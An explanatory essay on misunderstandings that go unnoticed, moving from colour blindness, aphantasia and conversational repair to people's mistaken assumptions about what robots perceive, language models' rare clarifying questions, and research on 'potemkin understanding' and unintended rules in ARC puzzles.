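People can also differ in what they feel and experience without knowing it. Red-green colour blindness affects about one in twelve men of northern European descent, but hardly anyone had described it before the late eighteenth century. A letter published in 1777 is about a shoemaker called Harris. As a boy, he had noticed that other children claimed to find cherries on a tree by their colour, while he could tell them from the leaves only by their size and shape.

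The chemist John Dalton gave the first well-known scientific account of colour blindness in 1794. He had long thought that other people chose poor names for some colours. When he asked whether a flower was blue or pink, they generally assumed he was joking. In 1792, he noticed that a pink geranium that looked sky-blue to him by day looked red by candlelight. His friends saw no great change, but his brother saw the same change he did.

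Dalton was 26 by then. He had used colour words all his life and had explained away the signs that he saw colours differently. Someone with his colour vision can learn from other people to call grass green and blood red. Candlelight exposed the difference because the flower changed colour for Dalton but looked much the same to his friends.

Mental imagery is harder to compare, since nobody can hold up an image for others to look at. In 1880 the scientist Francis Galton published the results of asking people to picture their breakfast table and describe how clear the picture was. To his surprise, many of the scientists he asked told him that they had no such pictures, and thought him fanciful for supposing that anyone did. They had taken phrases such as "the mind's eye" for figures of speech. Galton himself compared them to a colour-blind man who hasn't discovered his condition. (Later researchers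 who went back over his data concluded that he had exaggerated how common this was among scientists.)

The subject then received little attention until 2015, when the neurologist Adam Zeman and his colleagues described 21 people who had never been able to form mental pictures and named the condition *aphantasia*. Many had discovered it in their teens or twenties, when they learned from a conversation or a book that other people meant "picture it" more or less literally. Later surveys suggest just under 1% of people have no visual imagery, and about 4% have little or none.

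Involuntary reactions are some evidence that people with aphantasia have a different experience when they imagine things, rather than describing the same experience more cautiously. In a 2022 experiment, most people's pupils narrowed when they imagined a bright shape, as if they were looking at one, but the pupils of people with aphantasia, as a group, did not. But the difference may be subtler than an absence of images in the brain. A 2025 brain-imaging study found that activity in the visual cortex of people with aphantasia still carried information about what they were trying to imagine.

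### Why the gaps stay hidden

People miss misunderstandings partly because their own meaning feels obvious to them. Someone who says "The man is chasing a woman on a bicycle", and means that the man is cycling, may hear a clear pause after "woman" that the listener doesn't. Bernstein, Wilson and colleagues (2012) note that people who tap out the rhythm of a song also greatly overestimate how many songs a listener will recognise. The tapper presumably hears a tune in their head that the listener can't hear.

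But two findings don't fit this explanation. First, Keysar and Henly played recordings of their speakers to other people who also knew the intended meaning. If knowing the meaning were enough to cause the illusion, these overhearers would have consistently overestimated the listeners' understanding too, but they didn't. Keysar suggested that speakers feel in control of the outcome, like people who think a lottery ticket has a better chance because they picked the numbers. Second, listeners also overestimate understanding, although they don't know what the speaker meant.

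A smooth exchange may itself mislead listeners. Albert and de Ruiter (2018), in *Repair*, describe how people in conversation treat seeing no sign of misunderstanding as good enough reason to carry on. Listeners also expect what they hear to be relevant. Galantucci and Roberts suggested that this expectation, which normally helps people work out what a speaker means, may also lead them to find an innocent explanation for a message that makes no sense.

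People also tend to check that they understand each other only as far as the task requires. Friends who agree to meet by the red door don't need to see the same red, as long as they end up at the same door. Checking takes time, and asking someone to explain can seem rude or make the listener look slow, so people often avoid it. When mistakes would be very serious, they adopt special rules, such as the strict protocols that pilots and control towers follow. Galantucci and Roberts took these protocols as a sign that accurate communication takes a great deal of effort and doesn't come naturally.

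### What repair can and cannot catch

People do often check whether they have understood each other. Speakers find and fix misunderstandings through *repair*, which includes questions like "What do you mean?" In *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems*, Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues (2015) studied recordings of relatives and friends talking in 12 languages, including Argentine Sign Language and Siwu, spoken in Ghana. In 48.5 hours, they found 2,053 cases in which a listener signalled a problem so that the speaker could fix it, or about one every 1.4 minutes.

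Every language studied had the same three main ways for a listener to ask for clarification. A listener can say "Huh?", which leaves the speaker to work out what went wrong. They can ask about a particular part, as in "Who?" Or they can offer their own interpretation for the speaker to confirm, as in "She had a boy?" People generally chose the most specific option they could, which saves the speaker effort. They were more likely to say "Huh?" when there was noise, when two people had talked at once, or when they had been doing something else.

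Repair can prevent serious confusion. Lau and colleagues describe a message from the University of Chicago's hospital to the university's communications office about "a shooting on campus". The office's staff called back because the message frightened them, and learned that a film crew was at work and had made some doctors late. If the message had announced "a shoot", meaning a hunt, they might have been only puzzled and let it pass.

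The speaker can also start a repair if the reply shows that the listener misunderstood. Albert and de Ruiter give the example "No, I mean Al", said by someone whose listener had thought of a different person. But this works only if the misunderstanding changes the reply. If Dalton's friend said that the grass was very green this year, Dalton could agree, and neither would learn anything about the other's vision.

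All 2,053 of Dingemanse and colleagues' cases began with someone noticing a problem, so we can't use the total to estimate how many problems nobody noticed. Albert and de Ruiter point out that repair only has to achieve *apparent* understanding, and only enough for the conversation to resume. Written repairs don't always get that far. *Conversational repairs on Reddit* found that people on the discussion site often start repairs that nobody completes.

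Correcting a misunderstanding can also create a new one. Lau and colleagues tell the true story of a travel agent who asked a Mr Y. Bassok for his first initial and surname. He said "Y". She replied, "Because we need it for the reservation." He realised that she had heard "Why?", explained that Y was his initial, and spelled out "B-A-S-S-O-K". She said OK and sent him a ticket in the name of Y. Bass, apparently having heard the last two letters as the word "OK".

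More seriously, doctors miss misunderstandings about their patients. Lau and colleagues cite a 2010 study of junior doctors handing over patients at the end of a shift. For 60% of the patients, the incoming doctor did not identify the information the outgoing doctor considered most important. The doctors could ask each other questions, had the same training and knew that mistakes could be dangerous, yet they rated the quality of the handovers as high.

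### The double empathy problem

If people with similar minds miss so much, people with less similar minds probably miss more. In 2012 the sociologist Damian Milton, who is autistic, argued that autistic and non-autistic people fail to understand each other, and called this the *double empathy problem*. Psychologists had usually attributed such misunderstandings to a deficit in the autistic person. Milton defined the problem as a "disjuncture in reciprocity between two differently disposed social actors" (quoted in *The social self*). He thought it becomes more marked the more differently two people see the world.

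Catherine Crompton and colleagues tested this in 2020 by having 72 people retell a story in chains, with each person passing it to the next. Chains of autistic people preserved the details as well as chains of non-autistic people did. Chains that alternated between autistic and non-autistic people lost details faster, as Milton's theory would predict.

A larger study did not confirm this. In *Information transfer within and between autistic and non-autistic people*, Crompton, Foster and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with 311 people in Edinburgh, Nottingham and Dallas, using one fictional and one factual story. They published their predictions and methods in advance. Autistic and non-autistic chains again did not differ overall, though autistic chains lost details of the fictional story slightly faster. But this time the mixed chains did as well as the others. The evidence favoured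 a model in which the type of chain made no difference, by 125 to 1 for the factual story and about 8 to 1 for the fictional one.

Crompton and colleagues suggested that their second group of participants was more varied, so differences in age, gender and background may have hidden any effect of autism. That could be right, but it would mean the effect is fairly small. The task may also be a poor test of Milton's idea, because passing on a story mostly requires memory and clear speech. A person can repeat every detail without understanding why the storyteller cared about it.

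Other evidence is mixed. *Do you feel me?* describes a study in which non-autistic people were worse at recognising emotions in photographs of autistic faces than of non-autistic ones, as Milton would expect. But autistic people were just as bad at reading the autistic faces, so being autistic themselves did not help them. *All the workplace is a stage* acknowledges criticism that research has not shown that people of the same type understand each other better.

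There is somewhat better evidence that the two groups experience conversations differently. According to *Communication in Autistic Adults*, non-autistic pairs get on better the more they look at each other and make small responses such as "mm-hm", while autistic pairs get on better when they do less of this. A non-autistic person might therefore mistake an autistic partner's silence for a sign that something is wrong.

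One side may also notice a problem that the other misses. Foster, Ackerman and colleagues (2025), in *Rapport in same and mixed neurotype groups of autistic and non-autistic adults*, had 36 groups of four people spend five minutes building a tower. Autistic people reported less rapport when their group included non-autistic people, but non-autistic people reported about the same rapport whether or not their group included autistic people. Rapport isn't the same as understanding, but Crompton and colleagues also cite research in which non-autistic people said they had helped autistic people when there was no objective sign that they had.

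## Do people notice when a machine perceives or understands something different?

Even when people misunderstand each other, they can assume, usually correctly, that they see and hear roughly the same things. They seem to assume the same about robots, often wrongly. They also sometimes assume that a chatbot knows things only they know. The machine could reveal such mistakes by asking questions, but the language models that researchers have tested for this rarely did.

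### The perceptual belief problem

To predict what a robot will do, people have to work out what it believes about its surroundings. If the widow's robot hasn't detected the cup by her elbow, it may knock the cup over, and she will move it in time only if she realises the robot doesn't know it is there. *The Perceptual Belief Problem* (Thellman and Ziemke, 2021) is named after this difficulty. Most people don't know how a robot's senses work, so they can't reliably tell what it knows about a room they share, which makes it hard to talk to the robot about objects.

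A robot's appearance can make it harder for people to notice that it perceives or understands something differently. According to *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026), people infer a robot's abilities from its appearance quickly and largely automatically, and seeing fictional robots raises their expectations of real ones. Dolan (2026) reports in *The presence of robot eyes affects perception of mind* that people are far more likely to think a robot is capable of independent action and emotion if it has eyes.

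Thellman and Ziemke (2020), in *Do You See what I See?*, tested what people assume about a robot's sight. They showed 60 people a video of Pepper, a humanoid robot 1.2 metres tall, with a ball in one of two baskets. In the video, an experimenter drew a curtain in front of the robot, silently moved the ball to the other basket, and asked the robot to point to the ball. An eye tracker recorded which of the robot's arms people looked at before it moved. Anyone who thought the robot had missed the switch should have looked at the arm on the side of the original basket.

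When the curtain was opaque, 11 of the 13 people who looked at either arm expected the robot to be wrong. They assumed it couldn't see through a curtain that they couldn't see through, although a robot with radar might. When the curtain was transparent, 6 of 10 expected the robot to be right, which is close to chance. So people did not simply assume that the robot could see whatever they could.

The same people then watched the robot, and most of their first predictions turned out to be wrong. The robot kept pointing to the correct basket from behind the opaque curtain and to the wrong basket from behind the transparent one. Over five trials, the share of correct predictions went from 26% to 64%, 73%, 75% and 69%. People learned quickly from watching, though about three in ten predictions were still wrong at the end. They may not have learned what the robot could sense, because they could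 have predicted just as well by noticing that this robot was always right.

Telling people about the robot's senses had a less certain effect. Another 65 people watched similar videos. Before each one, about half read a sentence about the robot's senses, for example that it could see through things people can't see through. Those who read it predicted correctly 63% of the time, compared with 44% for the others, but the difference was not statistically significant. Thellman and Ziemke concluded that such information might not help much. However, the comparison includes only 74 predictions, because most people didn't look at either arm in time. A rough 95% interval for the benefit runs from −4 to +41 percentage points, so the sentence could have helped a great deal. It did help significantly in the trial with the opaque curtain.

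Learning by watching was also unusually easy here, because the robot's answer showed each time whether it had sensed the switch. Most household tasks don't show what a robot has sensed, since a robot that can't see colour, for example, will put the plates in the cupboard just as well as one that can.

### Where a robot can see

A robot with two cameras where a person's eyes would be seems to look at the world as a person does. People can see over an angle of more than 180 degrees, but Pepper's camera covers only 54.4 degrees from side to side. At a distance d, a camera with angle θ sees a strip of width

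w = 2d × tan(θ/2)

Pepper's view is about 1.03 times as wide as its distance from what it is looking at. When it stands half a metre from a table, it sees about half a metre of the table unless it turns its head.

Wang, Phatak and colleagues (2026), in *Indicating Robot Vision Capabilities with Augmented Reality*, describe an earlier study by their group in which a robot was tidying the middle of a table while someone at the right-hand end watched a video. The person asked the robot to pass a cup at the left-hand end. The robot had not had a chance to look there, but participants assumed it could see the cup and expected it to hand the cup over. When it didn't, they wanted an explanation.

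In the new experiment, 41 people aged 18 to 30 assembled a toy aeroplane from parts and tools on a table in front of Pepper. If they thought the robot could see an item they needed, they asked it to hand them the item. Otherwise, they said they would take it themselves. They wore headsets that could add virtual objects to the scene, and Wang and colleagues compared four ways of showing the limits of the robot's vision. One made its eyes look sunken, so that the edges of the sockets seemed to block its view to the sides. To match the robot's 54.4-degree field of view, a socket has to be nearly as deep as it is wide. The others put blocks beside the eyes, ran panels from the eyes to the table, or stood blocks on the table where the robot's view ended.

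| What people saw | Correct guesses | Confidence (out of 7) | Seconds to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary robot | 66% | 5.7 | 9.6 |
| Sunken eyes | 85% | 5.6 | 11.0 |
| Blocks beside the eyes | 71% | 5.3 | 9.5 |
| Panels from eyes to table | 81% | 6.2 | 6.6 |
| Blocks on the table | 95% | 5.9 | 11.4 |

With the ordinary robot, people were wrong a third of the time but about as confident as everyone else, so they could not tell from their confidence that they might be wrong. The differences in confidence were too small to be evidence that any display affected it.

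The accuracy figures are less firm than they look, because each person made only one guess per design. About eight more of the 41 people guessed correctly with the sunken eyes than with the ordinary robot. Wang and colleagues also tested each figure against the 50% expected from guessing, not against the figure for the ordinary robot. The blocks on the table probably still help, because they mark the boundary where people need to know it.

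One of the displays misled people in a new way. The four people who guessed wrong with the panels thought they were beams of vision coming from the robot's eyes, when they marked what the robot couldn't see. The headset's virtual objects are partly see-through, so people could see the tools through the panels, which made the mistake easier to make.

### Displaying other senses

Field of view is an easy limit to show because it has an edge that one can draw on a table, which a missing sense lacks. The widow's robot could show her a picture of the hall without colour, and she would see at once what was missing. But a picture couldn't show her that the robot has no sense of smell, because it would look the same either way.

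The robot could instead say what it perceives. *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations* (2025) suggests that robots might help people judge their abilities by explaining what they perceive, or by describing themselves in less human terms when people expect too much. For example, the widow would learn more from "my heat camera found no handprints on this coat" than from "I looked at this coat", wording that encourages her to imagine a person looking.

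The timing of such signals matters too. *How Can We Make Robots Intelligible?* found that people stopped seeing a robot's perception as the cause of its action if the action came before the signal or more than 600 milliseconds after it. The signals also had to match the robot's behaviour more than 90% of the time. A designer could meet both conditions with a light that comes on just before the robot picks something up. The light would show the widow that the robot had detected the coat, but not why it was taking the coat away.

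General warnings seem to help only a little. *Robot Demonstration Videos Should Include Transparency Disclosures* (2026) tested notices telling viewers whether a video used computer graphics or a person controlling the robot remotely. The notices made beliefs about what the robots could do 3.2% to 4.3% more accurate, but this improvement was no longer detectable later. A leaflet in the box saying that the robot cannot smell might be forgotten as quickly, although it would be more specific.

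### A remark only people could understand

People can also overestimate what a machine knows for reasons unrelated to its senses. Keysar had shown that people who know a speaker is being sarcastic expect a listener to detect the sarcasm. Petrasch and Jucks (2026) adapted Keysar's experiment in *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs*. They tested 327 students in German-speaking countries, using recordings made with ChatGPT's voice function.

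In one recording, a student called Hannah asks a chatbot how long the cafeteria will be open, and it says another half an hour. Half the participants heard that she arrived to find other students getting food, and the other half that she found the doors locked. In both versions she then tells the chatbot, "Thanks for sending me to the cafeteria," in the same neutral voice. The participants knew what Hannah had found, but the chatbot had no access to that information.

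Each participant judged six stories of this kind, three with a good outcome and three with a bad one. After bad outcomes, participants thought the student was being sarcastic 82% of the time. They said the chatbot had taken the remark as sarcastic in 35.8% of these cases, compared with 1.4% after good outcomes. The chatbot had the same information either way, so the two figures should have been equal. The 34-point difference measures *egocentric bias*, the tendency to judge what others know by what one knows oneself.

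The bias was smaller when participants had to choose the chatbot's next reply. They expected it to respond as if it had noticed the sarcasm, for example by apologising, in 17.7% of cases after bad outcomes and 3.75% after good ones. Perhaps choosing a reply made them think harder about what the chatbot could know. But they had already answered questions about sarcasm, which may have affected their choices.

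About two thirds of the students had extensive experience with chatbots, but this made no detectable difference to the results. The students were judging other people's conversations, so the bias might be stronger or weaker when people speak for themselves. Petrasch and Jucks also had no comparison group judging a human listener, so we can't tell whether people make this mistake more with machines than with people.

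Such a mistake could make a misunderstanding worse. Suppose the widow finds the hook empty and says bitterly, "Well, thank you for tidying the hall." If she thinks the robot can tell how she feels, she may expect it to put the coat back. But the robot may take her words as approval and become more confident in its rule.

### How often language models check

A machine could prevent some of these problems by checking what people mean. In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) measured how often an early model did this. They took 300 real conversations in which one person was supporting, teaching or persuading another. At each of that person's turns, they had GPT-3.5 write the next message based on the conversation so far. GPT-4 then labelled the moves that build common ground, which is the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that speakers share.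 The table gives the percentage of messages labelled as each of two kinds of question.

| Conversation | Clarification, people | Clarification, GPT-3.5 | Follow-up, people | Follow-up, GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional support | 3.1% | 0% | 27.9% | 10.8% |
| English lessons | 3.8% | 0.6% | 12.0% | 11.6% |
| Asking for a donation | 0.3% | 0% | 8.2% | 1.7% |

In one lesson, a student says that she is the leader of her class, like a president or mayor. The teacher asks, "Oh, like a head girl?" GPT-3.5 congratulates her and tells her it is a big responsibility. Its reply makes sense, but neither side could tell from it whether the model knew what she meant.

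Overall, the model's messages were 77.5% less likely than people's to contain any of the moves that Shaikh and colleagues counted, which also included acknowledgements such as "I see". The researchers then checked whether the model at least asked questions at the same points as people, using Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is how often the two agree about whether a given turn needs a certain move, and pₑ is how often they would agree by chance. The correction matters because clarification is rare. Two speakers who each ask on a random 3% of turns would agree on 94% of turns, simply because both usually say nothing, and their κ would be zero. For clarification, GPT-3.5's average κ was 0.002.

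Instructing the model to do better raised its follow-up questions in the emotional support conversations to 42% of messages, well above the human rate. Its requests for clarification rose only to 1.2%, and their timing was still no better than chance. Shaikh and colleagues also found that training on people's preferences between answers reduced moves of this kind overall. When people compare two replies, they may choose an answer over a question, even if the question would have served them better.

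### Breakdowns in real conversations

*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) compares records of people using two chatbot services for their own purposes with conversations in which a person played the assistant. Chatbot users corrected or rephrased their requests in roughly 23% of their messages, while people talking to a human assistant did so in about 7%. The comparison is only approximate because the conversations were about different tasks.

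The models and the human assistants both asked for clarification in 2% of their messages. The study's best-known figure, that people asked three times as often as the models, compares the models with users, who asked in 6% of their messages. The models differed more clearly from the human assistants in how often they gave more than the user had asked for and in how few follow-up questions they asked relative to users. They gave more than was asked for in 45% of their messages, compared with 5% for the human assistants. Chatbot users asked nearly 16 times as many follow-up questions as the models did, while users with a human assistant asked 1.7 times as many as the assistant.

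The models also said things like "I understand" too often, which Shaikh and colleagues thought gave a false sense of understanding. (The earlier study found too few acknowledgements, but it counted only messages that did nothing else.)

Users were more likely to signal a misunderstanding if they had just signalled one. In one service, 12% of users' first messages signalled a misunderstanding, for example by repeating an earlier request. After such a message, the chance that the next one also signalled a problem was 30%. This doesn't prove that the first misunderstanding caused the second, since a difficult request may go wrong repeatedly for the same reason. All these figures also include only problems that somebody noticed, so a wrong answer that the user accepted would count as a success.

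Shaikh and colleagues then built a test, RIFTS, from 1,740 opening messages. The seven models they tried responded correctly 96% of the time when no question was needed, but asked an appropriate question only 2% of the time when the test called for one. The overall accuracy of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, rose from about 25% to 54% when a second program predicted which requests would cause trouble and prompted it to ask a question.

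The 2% figure probably exaggerates the problem. The test counts "What causes tailbone pain?" as needing clarification because of how users were likely to continue after such messages, but many people would be happy with a direct answer. The scores are also a poor guide to the models in robots now, because the newest of the seven models tested, o3-mini, came out in early 2025. Still, the scores show that a model can be fluent and follow instructions well without asking the questions that would reveal a misunderstanding.

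### When a robot should ask

In a 2014 study, Joyce Chai and colleagues had people talk with a robot about surroundings that it perceived differently than they did. When the robot made little effort to confirm what it had understood, people could wrongly believe that they shared common ground with it. The researchers concluded that a robot should make an extra effort to show its partner how it represents the scene.

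Kopp and Krämer (2021), in *Revisiting Human-Agent Communication*, later argued for building this into conversation generally. People test their guesses about each other by saying a little, watching the response and adjusting. Kopp and Krämer thought that conversational systems of the time instead worked out a complete answer in one go. They also wrote that no system could hold a half-decent conversation. Language models have since disproved that, but their long answers and rare questions fit the rest of the criticism.

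A robot that asked about everything would be unbearable, so it needs a rule for when to ask. A simple one is to ask whenever

p × L > c

where p is the probability that it has misunderstood, L is the harm if it has and acts anyway, and c is the cost of bothering its owner. If packing the wrong thing would be 1,000 times as bad as an unnecessary question, the robot should ask whenever it thinks there is more than a 0.1% chance that it is wrong.

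This rule would not have saved the coat, because the robot would have estimated both p and L using its own concept of what matters, and both estimates would have been very low.

### Cues that expose a gap

The widow would therefore have had to notice the gap from her side. Whether a cue can help her depends on how much more likely it is if there is a gap than if there isn't. By Bayes' rule,

P(gap | cue) / P(no gap | cue) = [P(gap) / P(no gap)] × [P(cue | gap) / P(cue | no gap)]

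If the last fraction is close to 1, the cue should barely change her opinion. A robot with the wrong rule packs old magazines just as reliably as one that understands her, so watching it do this for weeks gives her almost no evidence that it understands. The same applies to "I understand" if the robot says it after every instruction, and to its eyes, which look the same whether or not it understands.

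These cues can still make her more confident. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* describes people who trust everything a robot does once it has earned their trust in one task. The widow might reason that a robot that tidies well and talks sensibly about tidying must know what she means.

A cue is useful only if it looks different when the robot has misunderstood. Blocks marking the robot's field of view on a table do this, because the widow can see whether a cup is inside or outside them. The robot could also state its interpretation of her instruction about things that don't matter before acting on it, by asking, "Shall I pack everything that nobody has touched since I arrived?" She might agree without thinking of the coat. She would be much more likely to notice the problem if the robot listed the items she would be least likely to put away, or held up the coat and asked.

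Even when a robot states its interpretation, this helps only if the robot acts on that interpretation, which it may not do because the part that produces speech may not be the part that controls what it puts in the box.

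## How can a machine give the right answers and still mean something else?

The widow's robot packed the right things for weeks because its concept of what matters matched hers for everything it had come across. A machine can likewise define a word correctly or solve a puzzle while using a different concept from the person who asked.

### The octopus on the telegraph cable

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), imagined two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands. They chat by telegraph through an underwater cable, which a very intelligent octopus taps. The octopus knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is good at finding statistical patterns and gradually learns to predict how B will reply to A. It then cuts the cable and starts answering in B's place.

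A notices nothing at first, because she and B mostly exchanged small talk and the octopus only has to write something coherent that sounds like B. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends B detailed instructions and asks how it went. The octopus can't build one, because it doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" stands for. But B often said "Cool idea, great job!" when A wrote about ropes and nails, so the octopus sends that. A may well be satisfied, though only because she supplies the meaning herself.

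Finally, a bear chases A. She grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon out of them. The octopus does not understand her and has no suitable reply of B's to copy. Bender and Koller thought that A would then realize that she was not talking to B, if she survived. They got the reply "You're not going to get away with this!" when they typed a similar plea into GPT-2, a language model from 2019.

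Bender and Koller defined meaning as the link between an expression and what a speaker uses it to communicate, which is about something outside language. Text contains only the expressions, so they concluded that a system trained only on text can't learn the link, however much text it has. They exempted systems that also learn from images or from people's labels. They also predicted that the octopus in their thought experiment, which imitates human messages, would need to memorise infinitely many replies to keep up the pretence, because people constantly have new things to say.

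### Replies to the octopus

Some critics, including Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill, distinguish what a word refers to from the rest of its meaning, such as how it relates to other words. They reply that the octopus lacks at most the first. It might know that people tie things with rope and that rope can snap, yet be unable to pick out a rope. *Language Models Model Language* (2025) goes further, adopting the linguist Mańczak's view that a language is the totality of its texts. On that view, an octopus that had read enough would know English and lack only knowledge of things such as coconuts. This may be a reasonable way to use the word "English", but A still needs advice from someone who knows about bears.

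Another reply is that text can contain more information about the world than the story suggests. Bender and Koller argued that a system trained on all the Java code on the website GitHub couldn't run a program, because it would never have seen what any program does. Colleagues pointed out that programmers also publish tests, which list inputs and the outputs they should produce. Bender and Koller accepted that a system designed to recognise those tests could learn something about what programs mean. Ordinary writing has a rough equivalent, since people describe a situation, what they did and how it turned out. A model that had read many accounts of bear attacks could give A sensible advice without ever having seen a bear, so its answer would no longer show whether it knew what a bear was.

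The prediction about behaviour has held up less well than the argument about meaning. Researchers often test models on new problems with puzzles in the style of the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) made 1,600 new puzzles about simple concepts such as "inside and outside". The best model they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, got every cell right 63% of the time, which it can't have done by memorising replies.

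Bender and Koller could answer that developers train such models on more than plain text, and that coloured grids differ from physical objects such as coconuts. But a system that has never handled anything evidently doesn't have to fail as soon as it meets something new.

Language models' failures are more scattered than the octopus's. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes models that could name a celebrity's parent but, given the parent, couldn't name the celebrity. Mondorf and colleagues gave each puzzle ten test grids. Qwen3.5-27B got at least one grid right on 93% of the puzzles, but all ten on only 23%. So of the puzzles where the model applied the rule correctly at least once, it did so every time on only about a quarter.

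### How many checks are enough?

Suppose the widow and her robot disagree about whether something matters for 1% of the objects in her home. She picks objects at random and asks the robot about each. The chance that n checks reveal no disagreement is

(1 − p)ⁿ

where p is the share of objects on which they disagree. With p = 0.01 and n = 100, this is 0.37. More than a third of the time, she could ask about 100 objects and find that the robot agreed with her about all of them. She would need 299 checks for a 95% chance of finding a disagreement.

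She can also work backwards from a clean record. The usual method is to find the value of p at which n clean checks would have had only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

After 100 checks that find no disagreement, the 95% upper bound on how often she and the robot disagree is about 3%. After 300, it is about 1%, so if her home contains 10,000 objects, they could still treat about 100 of them differently. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would take about 3,000 checks with no disagreement.

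Even these figures are too optimistic if the robot's future tasks differ from the ones she checked. Their overall rate of disagreement is

p = Σₖ wₖdₖ

where wₖ is the share of objects that are of kind k, and dₖ is how often they disagree about objects of that kind. Suppose they agree about everything except keepsakes that nobody touches, and disagree about all of those. If she checks the robot only in the kitchen, where there are no such keepsakes, she could make a million checks without finding a problem. If she then asks it to clear a wardrobe in which 30% of the things are her husband's, it will be wrong about 30% of them.

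She can adjust the bound if she knows how different the new task is. If no kind of object is more than c times as common in the new task as it was in her checks, the rate of disagreement can be at most c times as high. With 300 clean checks and c = 20, for example, the bound rises from 1% to 20%. But if the new task includes a kind of object that she never checked, no value of c is large enough, and her clean record sets no limit on the rate of disagreement. This happened with the coat, because she had never watched the robot sort anything that was both precious and untouched.

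### Correct definitions, failed use

Teachers can test people's understanding of a concept with a few questions, even though the concept has endless uses. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) suggested in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that this works because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku's lines have five, eight and five syllables will define haiku wrongly and also write them wrongly, so asking for a definition exposes the mistake.

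Mancoridis and colleagues call a minimal set of questions that exposes every human misunderstanding a *keystone*. If F is the set of ways in which people might interpret a concept, and f\* is the correct one, then a set of questions S is a keystone if

f(x) = f\*(x) for all x in S ⟹ f = f\*, for every f in F

A machine whose interpretation lies outside F could answer every question in S correctly and still have a different concept. This is called *potemkin understanding*, after the fake villages that supposedly had façades but no houses.

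Researchers asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. But when they had to produce or edit an example of a concept they had defined correctly, they failed 40% of the time. When they had to recognise examples, they were wrong a little over a quarter of the time. This was reported as a 55% failure rate because guessing scores 100% on the scale used.

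GPT-4o once explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, then wrote lines that didn't rhyme. When asked whether they rhymed, it correctly said they didn't. The coat robot, by contrast, applied one wrong rule consistently. Mancoridis and colleagues tested for inconsistency like GPT-4o's by having models produce examples and counterexamples, and later asking the same models to judge them. GPT-4o's judgments contradicted its earlier answers in about 32% of cases, compared with fewer than 2% for o3-mini.

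The study has several weaknesses. Giving a definition may be a poor test of understanding even for people, since students often memorise definitions that they can't use. Mancoridis and colleagues considered this, and found that models that had also classified several examples correctly did only modestly better on further ones. They had no human comparison group, and instead argued from examples that people who understood a concept wouldn't make such mistakes. This is convincing for rhymes but perhaps less so for game theory. In a second, automatic test, they counted any disagreement between a model's answer and its own later marking of that answer as a misunderstanding, although some may have been slips.

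A model can also overlook a bad definition because it already knows what the definition should say. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) reports a test in which models judged deliberately spoiled definitions. Every model missed the fault in 69 of them, 62 of which had structural faults, such as a missing phrase. Claude Opus 4.6 approved one incomplete definition while supplying the missing condition in its own reasoning. Like A on her island, it made sense of an inadequate message by filling in the rest. A robot might likewise fill in an incomplete instruction, but differently from how its owner would.

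### Right answers by unintended rules

A model can also reach the right answer by a rule nobody intended. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave three models 480 grid puzzles and asked them to state the rule as well as the answer. The models received the grids as numbers, with an arbitrary code from 0 to 9 for each colour. OpenAI's o3 got up to 77% of the answers right, compared with 73% for people, who saw the grids as pictures.

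In one puzzle, where each colour was coded as an arbitrary number, the answer was the colour in the middle. Claude Sonnet 4 instead proposed taking the second smallest of the numbers that appear least often. This rule fits the examples and gives the right answer, but it doesn't depend on which colour is in the middle. Changing the colours could make it fail, because it relies on their codes.

The researchers judged that about 27% of o3's correct answers came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about 19% for Claude and 7% for people. The models' answers nearly always matched their stated rules, so the rules probably give some indication of how the models solved the puzzles.

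The comparison with people is less secure than it looks. People given a grid of numbers might use number tricks too, and nobody has tested this. About 19% of the human rules for correct answers were missing or too unclear to classify. If all of those answers had come from unintended rules, the human figure would be 26%, almost the same as o3's. This is unlikely, but the true difference could be smaller than 20 points. An unintended rule also isn't necessarily a mistake, since more than one rule can fit a few examples.

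Accuracy scores can also understate what a model understands. When given pictures instead of numbers, o3 stated the intended rule for 40% of the puzzles but solved only 29%, so it sometimes found the rule but failed to apply it.

In *PotARCin*, some of the same researchers (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) tested newer models on more uses of a rule. They took 400 public ARC puzzles and added five further tasks for each. The models had to write a program for the rule, judge whether examples followed it, invent a new example, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from a finished grid to a possible starting grid. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 solved between 84% and 89% of the ordinary puzzles, and two other models did somewhat worse. But the models passed all five further tasks on only 21% to 58% of the puzzles, and on 1% to 8% of a set of 50 new puzzles.

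Part of this drop is arithmetic, since a model that passes each of five tests 85% of the time, independently, will pass all five only 44% of the time. Most of the models also ran with low reasoning effort, and the researchers didn't test how often people pass all five. Stronger evidence is that models frequently contradicted their own rule, even when they had written a correct program for it.

There is also evidence that models learn something more general than isolated tricks. Mondorf and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-27B's internal representations of puzzles tended to be close together when the puzzles required the same operation, such as moving or recolouring objects. A puzzle was closer to one with the same operation than to one with a different operation 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The figure was still 72% when they compared only puzzles that looked similar. They haven't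 shown that the model uses this structure to solve puzzles.

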